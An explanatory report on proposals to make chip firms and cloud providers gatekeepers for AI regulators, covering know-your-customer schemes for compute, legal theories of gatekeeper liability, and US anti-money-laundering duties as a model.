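# Chip firms and cloud providers as gatekeepers for AI regulators

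## What would it mean to make chip firms and cloud providers gatekeepers?

"Compute" usually means the computing power that AI models need. Developers use it to train a model, which means building it from large amounts of data, and the finished model uses it again to answer people's requests. Engineers measure compute in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run). The most capable models need so much compute that their developers use tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, in large data centres. Few companies make such chips, and few own data centres that large.

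Since 2023, a number of researchers, companies and officials have proposed that governments enlist chip firms and cloud providers to help regulate AI. These suppliers would identify their largest AI customers, record what those customers use, tell the authorities about some of them, and refuse service when a rule requires it. This would make them gatekeepers, private parties that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service and are legally responsible for doing so. Banks, for example, must turn away money launderers. A broader term, regulatory intermediary, covers any private body that checks regulated firms or enforces rules on a regulator's behalf. Most versions of the proposal begin with know-your-customer (KYC), the duty banks already have to establish who a customer is, who owns it, and what it wants the service for.

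### The supply chain

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches an AI developer. A chip firm designs it. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers five major designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most designers don't own factories, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor and the packaging that joins the two. Server makers mount the chips in racks with cooling and networking. Compute providers buy the racks, install them in data centres, and either rent them out (the cloud business) or keep them for their own use.

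TSMC took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue between April and June, against 5.9% for Samsung in second place, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and laptops. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

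| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Few companies operate at the top of the supply chain because each step takes huge investment and years of accumulated know-how, and because buyers have no substitutes. Cloud looks fairly competitive on Akimitsu's measure, which covers the cloud business, but ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That count includes Meta, which has mostly kept its chips for its own use. On either measure, a regulator would deal with a handful of large companies, whereas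 a banking regulator may deal with thousands.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists concentration as one of four properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Anyone with access can count the chips and the hours they run. Suppliers can also keep someone from using a chip, whereas an algorithm or data set is much harder to withhold once it has been copied.

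### What the proposal is for, and where it came from

A regulator that wants to know whether a company is training a dangerous model mostly has to ask the company. Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that oversight of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability) often relies on the developers' own reports, which developers have growing reasons to obscure. In their view, neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, provided practical ways to spot-check those reports. Compute providers already have some of the missing evidence. They bill by the chip and the hour, so they know roughly how much computing a developer has bought without relying on the developer's reports.

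The independence of this second source depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with very large stocks of their own, and SpaceXAI's parent also runs its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, thanks to chips it designs itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house use, so that no company could avoid them by claiming not to be a customer. That would close the legal loophole, but for three of the five developers, the second set of records would still come from the companies that own them.

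Industry proposed the idea before researchers worked it through. In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI* called on governments to license both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. It borrowed the "know your customer" (KYC) principle from banking, and suggested that data-centre operators report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Brad Smith, the company's president, took the plan to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) described the cloud as a "key control point" and asked for duties to know the customer, the cloud and the content. The cloud duty would require developers to use licensed data centres. The content duty concerned labels on AI-made images and video, and has little to do with compute. Microsoft was proposing regulation of its own business, since it had built the supercomputer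 on which OpenAI developed GPT-4.

Egan and Heim turned the idea into a specific proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023). US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them. To close this gap, Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks on every customer, foreign or domestic, who used more than a set amount of computation. They suggested starting the threshold at about the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models then reached, and reviewing it regularly as training methods improved.

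Egan and Heim put the check at the cloud provider rather than the chip firm because a chip firm has control only at the sale. Nobody can recall an exported chip or govern what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud provider meters its customer's use continuously and can cut off service at any time. They left hardware suppliers as a possible later addition, but others would start there. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, had urged the US to restrict its best chips to buyers who accept minimum safety standards.

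In March 2024 Heim and Egan, now with six co-authors, expanded the plan in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The earlier paper covered training. They extended the plan to running finished models and added duties well beyond checking identities. They presented it as a conceptual model and left open which parts would work.

### Four roles, and reporting

Heim and colleagues divided what a compute provider could do into four roles.

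- As a *securer*, the provider protects the developer's work from theft. It might use guards, access controls and firewalls to stop an intruder from copying a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.
- As a *record keeper*, it stores who rented how much, and when. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use the records to trace the company that trained it.
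- As a *verifier*, it checks what a customer has declared. A developer might state that it is training several small models, none of which needs to be notified, and the provider would compare that with the pattern of use.
- As an *enforcer*, it withholds compute, for instance until a developer proves that it has told the government about a large training run.

Record keeping requires little beyond the records that firms already produce for billing, while verifying takes active work and some judgement. Only an enforcer is a gatekeeper in the strict sense, because the other roles don't involve withholding anything. A government could therefore adopt much of the plan without making any firm a gatekeeper in that sense.

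Reporting to the authorities is separate from all of these roles, which cover what a provider does with its own buildings, files and customers. A report gives information to the state and needs its own legal basis. A provider can keep records for years and hand over none of them until a warrant arrives. It can also verify what a customer tells it, or turn a customer away, without informing the regulator. Heim and colleagues would leave the information with the provider in many cases, and would have regulators require providers to report unprompted only for particular events, such as a large training run. The distinction matters to customers, who may accept that their supplier knows how much they use but still object to the government knowing.

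### One customer, from order to refusal

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 30,000 chips for six months. By the standards of the leaders this is a small order: Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick). It is still enough to matter. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and assume the start-up gets 40% of that out of it in practice. Then

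30,000 chips × 0.4 × 10^15 operations × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^24 operations a day.

At that rate, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model at that level. We will use the same threshold here and combine the designs of 2023 and 2024.

Before the start-up can use any chips, the provider establishes who it is. The government has already set the threshold and decided which facts the provider must collect. Egan and Heim's list of facts includes proof of incorporation, the directors, and everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider checks the answers against company registers and the government's lists of restricted parties, and judges whether the documents are convincing. It should have time for this, since an order of this size usually goes through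 a sales team.

The start-up also declares what it wants the chips for and whether it will sublet any of them. It might declare a dozen mid-sized models, all well below the threshold. The start-up alone decides what to declare, and the provider may have trouble checking it. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services, which are built so that the provider cannot see the customer's data.

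Once the cluster is running, the provider tracks total compute use and usage patterns without inspecting the customer's code. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would trigger after roughly 48 and 77 days. The warnings are mainly useful for customers whose use grows gradually, since the contract already showed how much this customer would use. They also cannot distinguish a dozen mid-sized models from one very large one, because the total is the same. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to look at how the chips are networked and how the work is spread across them, and someone on its staff has to decide whether this matches what the customer declared.

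Now suppose the usage doesn't fit, because all 30,000 chips seem to have been working on a single job since the first week. The provider asks for an explanation, much as a bank would query an odd transfer, and reports the case if the answer is poor. The government has defined in advance what must be reported. In Egan and Heim's version, this includes funding of unclear origin, strong ties to a country of concern, and requests for far more compute than leading models normally take. Under a safety law, it could also include a training run that the developer failed to declare. The provider decides whether the customer matches the description, and the regulator then decides whether to investigate.

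Who decides to refuse a customer compute depends on how the law is written. Legislators can decide in advance by barring providers from supplying compute above the threshold to customers without proof of notification. Egan and Heim would also let the government order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the scheme's rules. A provider can also act under its own terms of service, without a decision by any public official. It can take milder measures, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips.

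In this scenario, officials set the thresholds, write the lists and can give the final order. Between those steps, a company's compliance staff decide whether a customer's explanation is consistent. Unless the regulator investigates for itself, it learns only about the cases where the staff think the explanation is inconsistent.

If the start-up had bought the chips, most of these steps would disappear. The chip firm or server maker could identify the buyer and ask about its plans before delivery. After that, the seller could not measure the start-up's use of the chips or cut it off unless the hardware had some built-in control.

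### Three purposes

People give three different reasons for supplier screening and often don't separate them. Egan and Heim, for example, proposed one scheme for both export control and domestic safety.

Governments have lately been most active in keeping advanced chips from hostile states. On 19 November 2026, a new rule took effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to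 stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

Stopping cybercrime is an older concern. In 2021 President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud firms verify and record the identity of people who open accounts, because attackers were using rented servers. Large providers also screen users voluntarily. Smith told the Senate that they look for hostile users with machine learning, disable their accounts and check new accounts for fraud. An attacker may need only a small account, so a threshold set for frontier AI would miss most of the accounts relevant to cybercrime.

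The rest of this discussion concerns enforcing AI safety rules, which poses a different problem. The customer may be a respected domestic company with nothing to hide about its owners. The regulator wants to know how large a model the company is training and whether it has done the testing or given the notice that the law requires. The start-up with the 30,000 chips could pass every export and cybercrime check and still break such a rule. Most practical experience with gatekeepers comes from export control and cybercrime, and from banks before them. That experience is much more useful for establishing who a customer is than for judging whether a known customer's training run complies with the law.

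## When should a supplier answer for its customer's wrongdoing?

In the United States, a company that sells an ordinary service usually doesn't answer for what its customers do with it, even if it knows some are breaking the law. The Supreme Court has confirmed this twice since 2023. So compute providers would probably become gatekeepers for AI safety only if legislators required it, and legislators would need a reason to depart from the normal rule. Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s about what counts as a good reason, mostly with accountants, lawyers and banks in mind.

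### What US courts require without a special statute

In Twitter v. Taamneh, the family of a man killed by an ISIS member in a Turkish nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A federal statute lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives it substantial assistance. The Supreme Court unanimously read this as requiring conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrong. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the companies had done little to keep ISIS off their platforms, but that this did not amount to participation.

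Cox v. Sony was a harder case for the supplier, because it had received very specific warnings. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) recounts the dispute, in which a monitoring company notified Cox, an internet provider, of over 160,000 instances of alleged piracy by its subscribers. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but music companies thought this inadequate, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had supplied a service knowing that people would use it to infringe. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. It held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment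 for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, stressed the Court's statement that mere knowledge is not enough. The Court also ruled out liability "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts", as quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

A cloud provider would be in much the same position as Cox if it rented chips to a developer that it knew had skipped a required safety test. It would not have encouraged the breach, and its chips have many lawful uses. The two decisions interpret copyright law and one anti-terrorism statute, so they don't settle how a state court would rule on a negligence claim after an AI accident. But such claims are too uncertain for a regulator to base a system of oversight on them.

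A statute that requires a supplier to monitor its customers can make it liable where it otherwise would not be. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, compared three companies whose business had allegedly helped terrorists. Google won a case much like Taamneh in 2023 and took on no new duties. HSBC, which as a bank had a legal duty to monitor its customers' transactions, paid an $85 million fine for monitoring them poorly. The French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist groups and paid about $780 million. Almost any legal system would punish Lafarge's knowing participation. HSBC is the relevant model for compute providers because its penalty was for poor monitoring.

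### Kraakman's test

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard, gave the standard account of when to create such duties in *Gatekeepers* (1986). Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for making a gatekeeper liable. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
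- Private parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whoever else it could buy from.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, since a supplier that polices its customers will strain its relations with all of them.

The condition about penalties is there because punishing the wrongdoer is normally simpler. In theory a government can deter almost anything with a large enough fine, even if it seldom catches anyone. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company $100 million and the chance of detection is 10%. A fine above $1 billion makes the breach a losing bet on average. But a start-up with only $200 million can't pay that fine, so it stands to lose at most $200 million, or $20 million on average. According to Huang,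 the government then has to catch more offenders, which is expensive, so it usually looks for someone who can do so more cheaply. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, concluded from this that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the wrongdoing company and its staff deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives do. Tuch thought this very hard to establish.

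Frontier AI meets the condition only in part. The leading developers are rich and easy to find, so fines on them should work better than fines on most offenders. Penalties are weaker against a thinly funded start-up, a foreign customer beyond the reach of the courts, or any company whose model could do more damage than the company is worth. For the leading developers, a gatekeeper would therefore mostly help the regulator detect breaches, which is a smaller benefit than stopping someone the law can't otherwise reach.

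When misconduct is intentional, how reliably a gatekeeper prevents it depends heavily on how easily the wrongdoer can find another supplier after an honest one refuses (Kraakman 1998, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*). An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts achieves little if the client can hire someone who will the next day.

Kraakman separated gatekeepers, who withhold something the wrongdoer can't do without, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities what they know. A gatekeeper acts on its own judgement, whereas a whistleblower needs only information and leaves the next step to the regulator. Kraakman further divided gatekeepers into bouncers and chaperones. A bouncer turns people away at the start on simple grounds, as a seller does when it checks buyers against a sanctions list. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can watch and influence what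 the client does. Most proposals for compute providers combine all three roles. The provider would check identities as a bouncer, monitor training runs as a chaperone, and report to the regulator as a whistleblower.

### Would the market do the job?

Some scholars would try other measures before any mandate. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, studied certifiers, companies that vouch for the quality of what someone else sells, as an investment bank does when it sells a company's new shares. A certifier that vouches for bad products loses buyers' trust and can no longer charge as much, so its contracts alone often give it enough reason to screen. If buyers can't tell careful certifiers from careless ones, Choi would have the government publish their track records. Choi also proposed "self-tailored liability" for cases where certifiers might promise care and then cheat. Each certifier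 would file its own screening procedures with the government, choose how long to be bound by them, and accept civil or even criminal penalties for departing from them.

This argument depends on the market. Gerner-Beuerle pointed out in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (2009) that reputation disciplines gatekeepers only where there is real competition and customers can judge quality. Auditors met neither requirement very well. After Arthur Andersen broke up in 2002, four firms audited 78% of US public companies, and the audit market scored 2,566 on the concentration index that Akimitsu used for the AI supply chain. Cloud platforms score 1,410, so on competition alone they look better placed than auditors did.

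The bigger difficulty is that nobody pays cloud providers to vouch for anything. An investor who loses money on badly audited shares can avoid that auditor's clients in future. Someone harmed by an AI model has no dealings with the cloud provider whose chips the developer used to train it. The developer chooses the provider, and may well prefer a lax one. Choi meant self-tailored liability for markets in which contracts link everyone concerned, but cloud providers have no contract with the public. Providers have commercial reasons to stop unpaid bills, stolen accounts and hackers, but very little reason to care whether a paying customer has notified the government of a training run. Kraakman's condition about weak private incentives therefore seems to hold.

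### What liability does to prices

A supplier that must pay for its customers' wrongdoing will raise its prices to cover the expected liability. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, showed that if the supplier can't tell law-abiding customers from wrongdoers, it charges them all more, which may drive out only the law-abiding ones instead of deterring wrongdoers.

Suppose a provider has 100 clients, two of whom will do wrong, and it owes $50 million for each wrong. Its expected bill is $100 million, so it must charge each client $1 million more to break even. A client will leave if that increase exceeds its surplus, which is the most it would pay above the old price. A lawful client with a surplus of $0.5 million therefore leaves, while a wrongdoer with a surplus of $5 million stays. The wrongdoer will pay more because its misconduct is profitable or because few other providers would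 serve it.

Each departure then raises the price further for the remaining clients, since fewer of them share the same bill. If 50 lawful clients leave, the increase for the other 50 is $2 million each. The wrongdoers stay until the increase passes $5 million, which happens only when fewer than 20 clients are left. If every lawful client had a surplus of $0.5 million, all 98 would leave. The two wrongdoers would then face an increase of $50 million each and leave as well, so liability would have prevented the wrongs by closing the business.

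Hamdani's model has a more hopeful side, which is that liability also gives the supplier a reason to find the wrongdoers. Suppose that the provider can screen its clients for $0.3 million each and catch 90% of wrongdoers before they do any harm. On average 0.2 wrongdoers get through, and the sums become

screening: 100 × $0.3 million = $30 million

remaining liability: 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million

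increase per client: $40 million ÷ 98.2 clients ≈ $0.41 million.

The lawful client with a surplus of $0.5 million now stays, and the expected harm has fallen from $100 million to $10 million.

The result depends on what share of wrongdoers the screening catches. With all 100 clients, the provider would save money by screening if it caught more than 30% of wrongdoers, because the liability avoided would exceed the $30 million cost. But the price increase falls below $0.5 million only if screening catches about 81% or more. Between those two rates, the provider screens and the lawful clients still leave. The example also assumes that no lawful client fails the check. If screening wrongly rejected 5% of them, the provider would turn away about five lawful clients to stop fewer than two wrongdoers.

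In the market for compute, Hamdani's effect would fall mainly on small customers. A leading developer gains so much from its chips that a modest price increase wouldn't make it leave, but a university or a young start-up might. A high threshold, such as the one Egan and Heim proposed, would protect these small customers as long as the provider charged its compliance costs only to customers above the threshold.

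Contracts could also undo much of the effect of gatekeeper liability. A provider could require each developer to reimburse it for any damages. A developer that can afford to pay would then bear the cost of its own wrongdoing, much as it would have without gatekeeper liability. In the 1998 survey, Kraakman makes the general point that shifting liability between employers or other principals and their agents changes little when both can pay and can bargain easily. Liability for compute providers would matter most with customers who can't cover the damage they might do.

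### Which standard of liability?

Legislators who want suppliers to screen customers must decide when a supplier has to pay for a customer's wrongdoing. Under *negligence*, it pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays however careful it was. In the early 2000s, two law professors proposed limits on strict liability. John Coffee would cap what a gatekeeper owes at a multiple, such as ten times, of the most it recently earned from the client in a year. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy 2001) proposes that the gatekeeper pay a publicly disclosed percentage of the damages its client owes, with a legal minimum. The law can also set *fixed duties*, such as identifying customers and keeping records, and fine a firm that neglects them even if no one is harmed.

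The table applies these rules to a developer that pays its cloud provider $1 billion a year. It uses Coffee's multiple of ten and a 5% share for Partnoy's rule, and assumes that courts award damages equal to the harm.

| Rule | Undeclared training run, no harm | $20 billion of harm | $200 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, careful provider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, careless provider | 0 | $20 billion | $200 billion |
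| Strict liability | 0 | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Coffee's cap | 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Partnoy's share | 0 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Fixed duties, provider complied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed duties, provider did not comply | Fine | Fine | Fine |

Under strict liability, courts needn't decide what reasonable care would have been. This is an advantage for a new activity like screening AI customers, where judges have no industry custom to guide them. The main weakness is that a provider can't lose more than it owns, so a $200 billion judgment would deter most providers no more than a smaller one that also bankrupted them. Even Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, called unlimited strict liability draconian and thought it would make gatekeeping unprofitable.

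Partnoy and Coffee disagreed about how to limit gatekeepers' liability. Coffee's cap keeps gatekeepers solvent, but once the harm exceeds the cap, a gatekeeper owes no more for a huge disaster than for a large one. Partnoy also noted that a gatekeeper can't easily charge for risk under the cap, because each extra dollar it charges a risky client adds ten dollars to its possible liability. Coffee doubted that a handful of audit firms would compete to accept more liability than the legal minimum, and the same doubt applies to a handful of cloud providers. But Coffee's cap has an advantage for compute that it lacks for auditing, because a developer's payments to its cloud provider roughly track how much computing it uses, and regulators already use that measure to pick out the most capable models.

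Strict liability can also discourage a supplier from looking for misconduct. Kraakman's survey, drawing on work by Jennifer Arlen, describes this problem for companies that monitor their own employees. If nobody else is likely to discover the misconduct, a company that investigates may only produce evidence against itself. Early online services faced a similar problem. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a US court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and did not hold it liable for a libel on its service. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it screened what users posted. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. A cloud provider that studies its customers' workloads would run the same risk as Prodigy unless the law protected it.

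Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, proposed combining high penalties for misconduct with a large reduction for companies that carry out their compliance duties. They wrote about companies and their own staff, but the same idea applies to suppliers and their customers. A provider that kept good records and asked sensible questions would pay little if a customer deceived it, while one that had avoided finding out what its customers were doing would pay a lot.

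Another option is to let suppliers meet their duty by reporting. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels suggested this for lawyers, accountants and underwriters, using money-laundering rules as their model. A gatekeeper would report any suspicion to a regulator and gain immunity from later claims, as long as it kept acting in good faith. Tuch supported the idea but found the immunity hard to get right, because a provider with broad immunity can file a report and then stop watching, while under narrow immunity the report serves as proof that the provider knew. Cox v. Sony complicates the idea further, because a company gains little from immunity if it wasn't liable anyway. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome, raised this problem about copyright law, which already offered internet providers protection in return for acting against pirates. As Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers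 Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* reports, she warned that the ruling would "eviscerate" that bargain, because providers would now escape liability even if they made no effort.

For AI safety rules, fixed duties with fines look like the best starting point. Many of these rules require a developer to notify the government or run tests before anything has gone wrong. A breach may injure nobody, in which case any rule that depends on damages produces a payment of zero, as the table's first column shows. However, companies tend to do only what fixed duties require. Arlen and Kraakman's sliding penalties could encourage them to do more, if regulators reserved the heaviest fines for providers that had ignored obvious signs of a customer's wrongdoing.

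### Several suppliers with one customer

The discussion so far has assumed a single gatekeeper. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) observed that large business deals involve lawyers, bankers and accountants, who each depend on the others' work. If each sees only part of the deal, all of them can do their jobs properly and still miss a fraud. Earlier writers had assumed that any one of them could stop a fraud alone.

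The same problem arises with compute in two ways. Each company in the supply chain, from the chip designer to a tenant that sublets, may rely on the next to know who the final user is. Leading developers also rent from more than one cloud provider. If a developer did the first half of a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations with one provider and the second half with another, each would see 6 × 10^25 operations. That would trigger Egan and Heim's warning at 50% of a 10^26 threshold, but neither provider would see the developer exceed the threshold.

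Sharing liability can also make each supplier less careful. In the earlier example, $30 million of screening prevents $90 million of expected liability. If four suppliers served the same clients and split the liability equally, a supplier that paid for the screening alone would reduce its own expected liability by only $22.5 million. None would do so, although together they would come out $60 million ahead. Tuch compared gatekeepers in this position to several people who jointly cause an injury, and suggested reforms that would compel the gatekeepers to cooperate. In the later article, Tuch also proposed encouraging them to pool what they know, since separate pieces of information may look suspicious only when combined. Cloud providers are competitors, and their customers expect confidentiality, so a regulator is probably better placed than the providers to combine usage totals. The providers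 would then have to report more customers to the government, including many whom nobody suspects of anything.

### Applying the test to four kinds of supplier

A chip designer has plenty of power at the moment of sale because a refused buyer has few other suppliers to turn to. But it can do little more than act as a bouncer, refusing sales to certain buyers, because developers break safety rules during training or afterwards, possibly years after the sale. The designer also often sells to server makers and may never deal with the final user. On Kraakman's test, it is a reasonable gatekeeper for keeping chips from buyers the government has already named, but a poor one for judging a training run that nobody has planned yet.

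A server reseller is closer to the buyer. It knows the delivery address and the size of the order, and it can ask what the machines are for, so simple checks take little effort. But unless every reseller applies the same rules, a buyer turned away by one can go to another or set up a new company and try again. A small reseller may also have so few assets that the threat of liability deters it no more than it would deter the wrongdoer. Licensing resellers, or making the chip designer answer for those it supplies, would address some of these problems.

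A cloud provider comes closest to meeting the conditions, since it can monitor a customer's use, stop the service partway through a training run, and usually pay a serious fine. But the customer can try other clouds, so refusal works only if other providers, including those abroad, would refuse too. The provider may also be unable to tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one, and may not want to lose a customer worth billions. If the developer's finished models run on the same cloud, cutting off the developer would also cut off everyone who uses those models. Kraakman wanted legislators to count this kind of harm to innocent people. It is a reason for the provider to be able to stop one training job and leave the rest of the service running.

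A developer that owns its data centres fails the test outright, because gatekeeping requires a separate company that can refuse the wrongdoer something it needs. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are each both developer and data-centre owner. Employees who run the data centres could in theory refuse the employees who train the models, but both report to the same chief executive. Kraakman's survey points to a similar limit on corporate liability, which is that penalties on a company do little when the senior managers who are supposed to supervise it are responsible for the misconduct. Arlen's problem also applies most directly to a company that looks for its own breaches, because any breach it finds is evidence against itself.

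The law can still require such a company to keep records and file reports, as Heim and colleagues recommend. This is ordinary regulation of a developer, and it relies on inspectors, outside auditors and protected whistleblowers to check that the records are true.

A gatekeeping rule that covered only rented compute would also give developers a new reason to buy their own. The largest developers are the most able to do so, and they are the ones regulators most want to watch. To find an outside gatekeeper for them, a regulator would have to go further up the supply chain. For Meta, that could mean the companies that sell it chips. Google designs its own chips, so the nearest outside company able to withhold something essential may be the manufacturer, which has no way of knowing what model a chip will train.

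## How do banks' anti-money-laundering duties work, and what have they achieved?

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they seem to come from a lawful source. A drug dealer might deposit cash in a bank as a restaurant's takings. Large sums are hard to use without a bank, so governments make banks check their customers and report suspicious ones. The proposals for compute providers borrow heavily from this system. It has run for more than fifty years and produced many statistics, but few of them measure its effect on crime.

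### The laws behind the system

Congress built the US system in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, and a 1986 law made money laundering itself a federal crime. The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions, protected banks that did so, and barred them from telling the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added stricter identity checks and let banks share information with each other. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 told the Treasury to look for reporting rules that were more burdensome than useful.

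Most other countries have similar laws because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven countries founded in 1989. It first issued its 40 Recommendations in April 1990, according to RUSI's *Deep Impact?* They range from identity checks to penalties for banks. FATF's main sanction, as Egan and Heim describe it, is a public list of countries that lack effective safeguards. It can't fine banks or governments, but it asks its members to treat customers from listed countries with extra caution, which makes business slower and more expensive for those customers.

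### From a new account to a report

Suppose a small company that imports used cars wants a US bank account. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, the bank must collect and verify the company's name, address and tax number. It must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control the company. The bank has to name one person with significant responsibility for managing the company and everyone who owns at least 25% of it. If five partners owned 20% each, the bank would only need the name of whoever runs the business. Egan and Heim's list for compute providers uses the same 25% threshold.

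The bank also asks what the company does and what payments to expect, and gives it a risk profile. A business that takes cash and sends money abroad would probably count as risky, so the bank might ask for invoices or review the account more often. The law requires closer checks in some cases, such as private accounts of senior foreign politicians.

After that the bank monitors the account, mostly with software. The bank must send the government a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000. Suppose the car importer deposits $9,500 in cash on six days in two weeks. The company may be splitting its deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, which is a crime known as structuring. The software raises an alert, and an employee looks into it.

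If the employee finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). The duty applies to transactions of $5,000 or more when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that lawmakers deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid.

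US law shields a bank from civil liability for reporting its own customer. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer, who could otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. This secrecy means that innocent people usually never get the chance to correct a mistake. Takáts mentions a well-publicised false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, but few people who are wrongly reported are famous enough for the press to cover the mistake.

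Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't freeze the account, and the bank may keep serving the customer. In Kraakman's terms, a bank that reports a customer is a whistleblower, and it acts as a gatekeeper only when it turns a customer away or closes an account.

Each country has a financial intelligence unit that receives the reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. It analyses some reports and lets investigators search the rest. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 agencies with access to its search tool and almost 64 million searches in the year. Agencies that have linked the data to their own computer systems made most of those searches. Units in different countries exchange information through the Egmont Group, which has 182 members.

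Banking regulators inspect banks for written procedures, trained staff, an officer in charge and independent tests of the programme. According to GAO, they cited violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised each year between 2015 and 2018, though few of these were serious weaknesses in a bank's programme. FinCEN can also impose fines, which totalled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

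### How much of this do investigators use?

US firms filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about 13,000 a day, in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. These FinCEN figures cover casinos, money transmitters and other businesses as well as banks. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. Filings are still rising by both counts.

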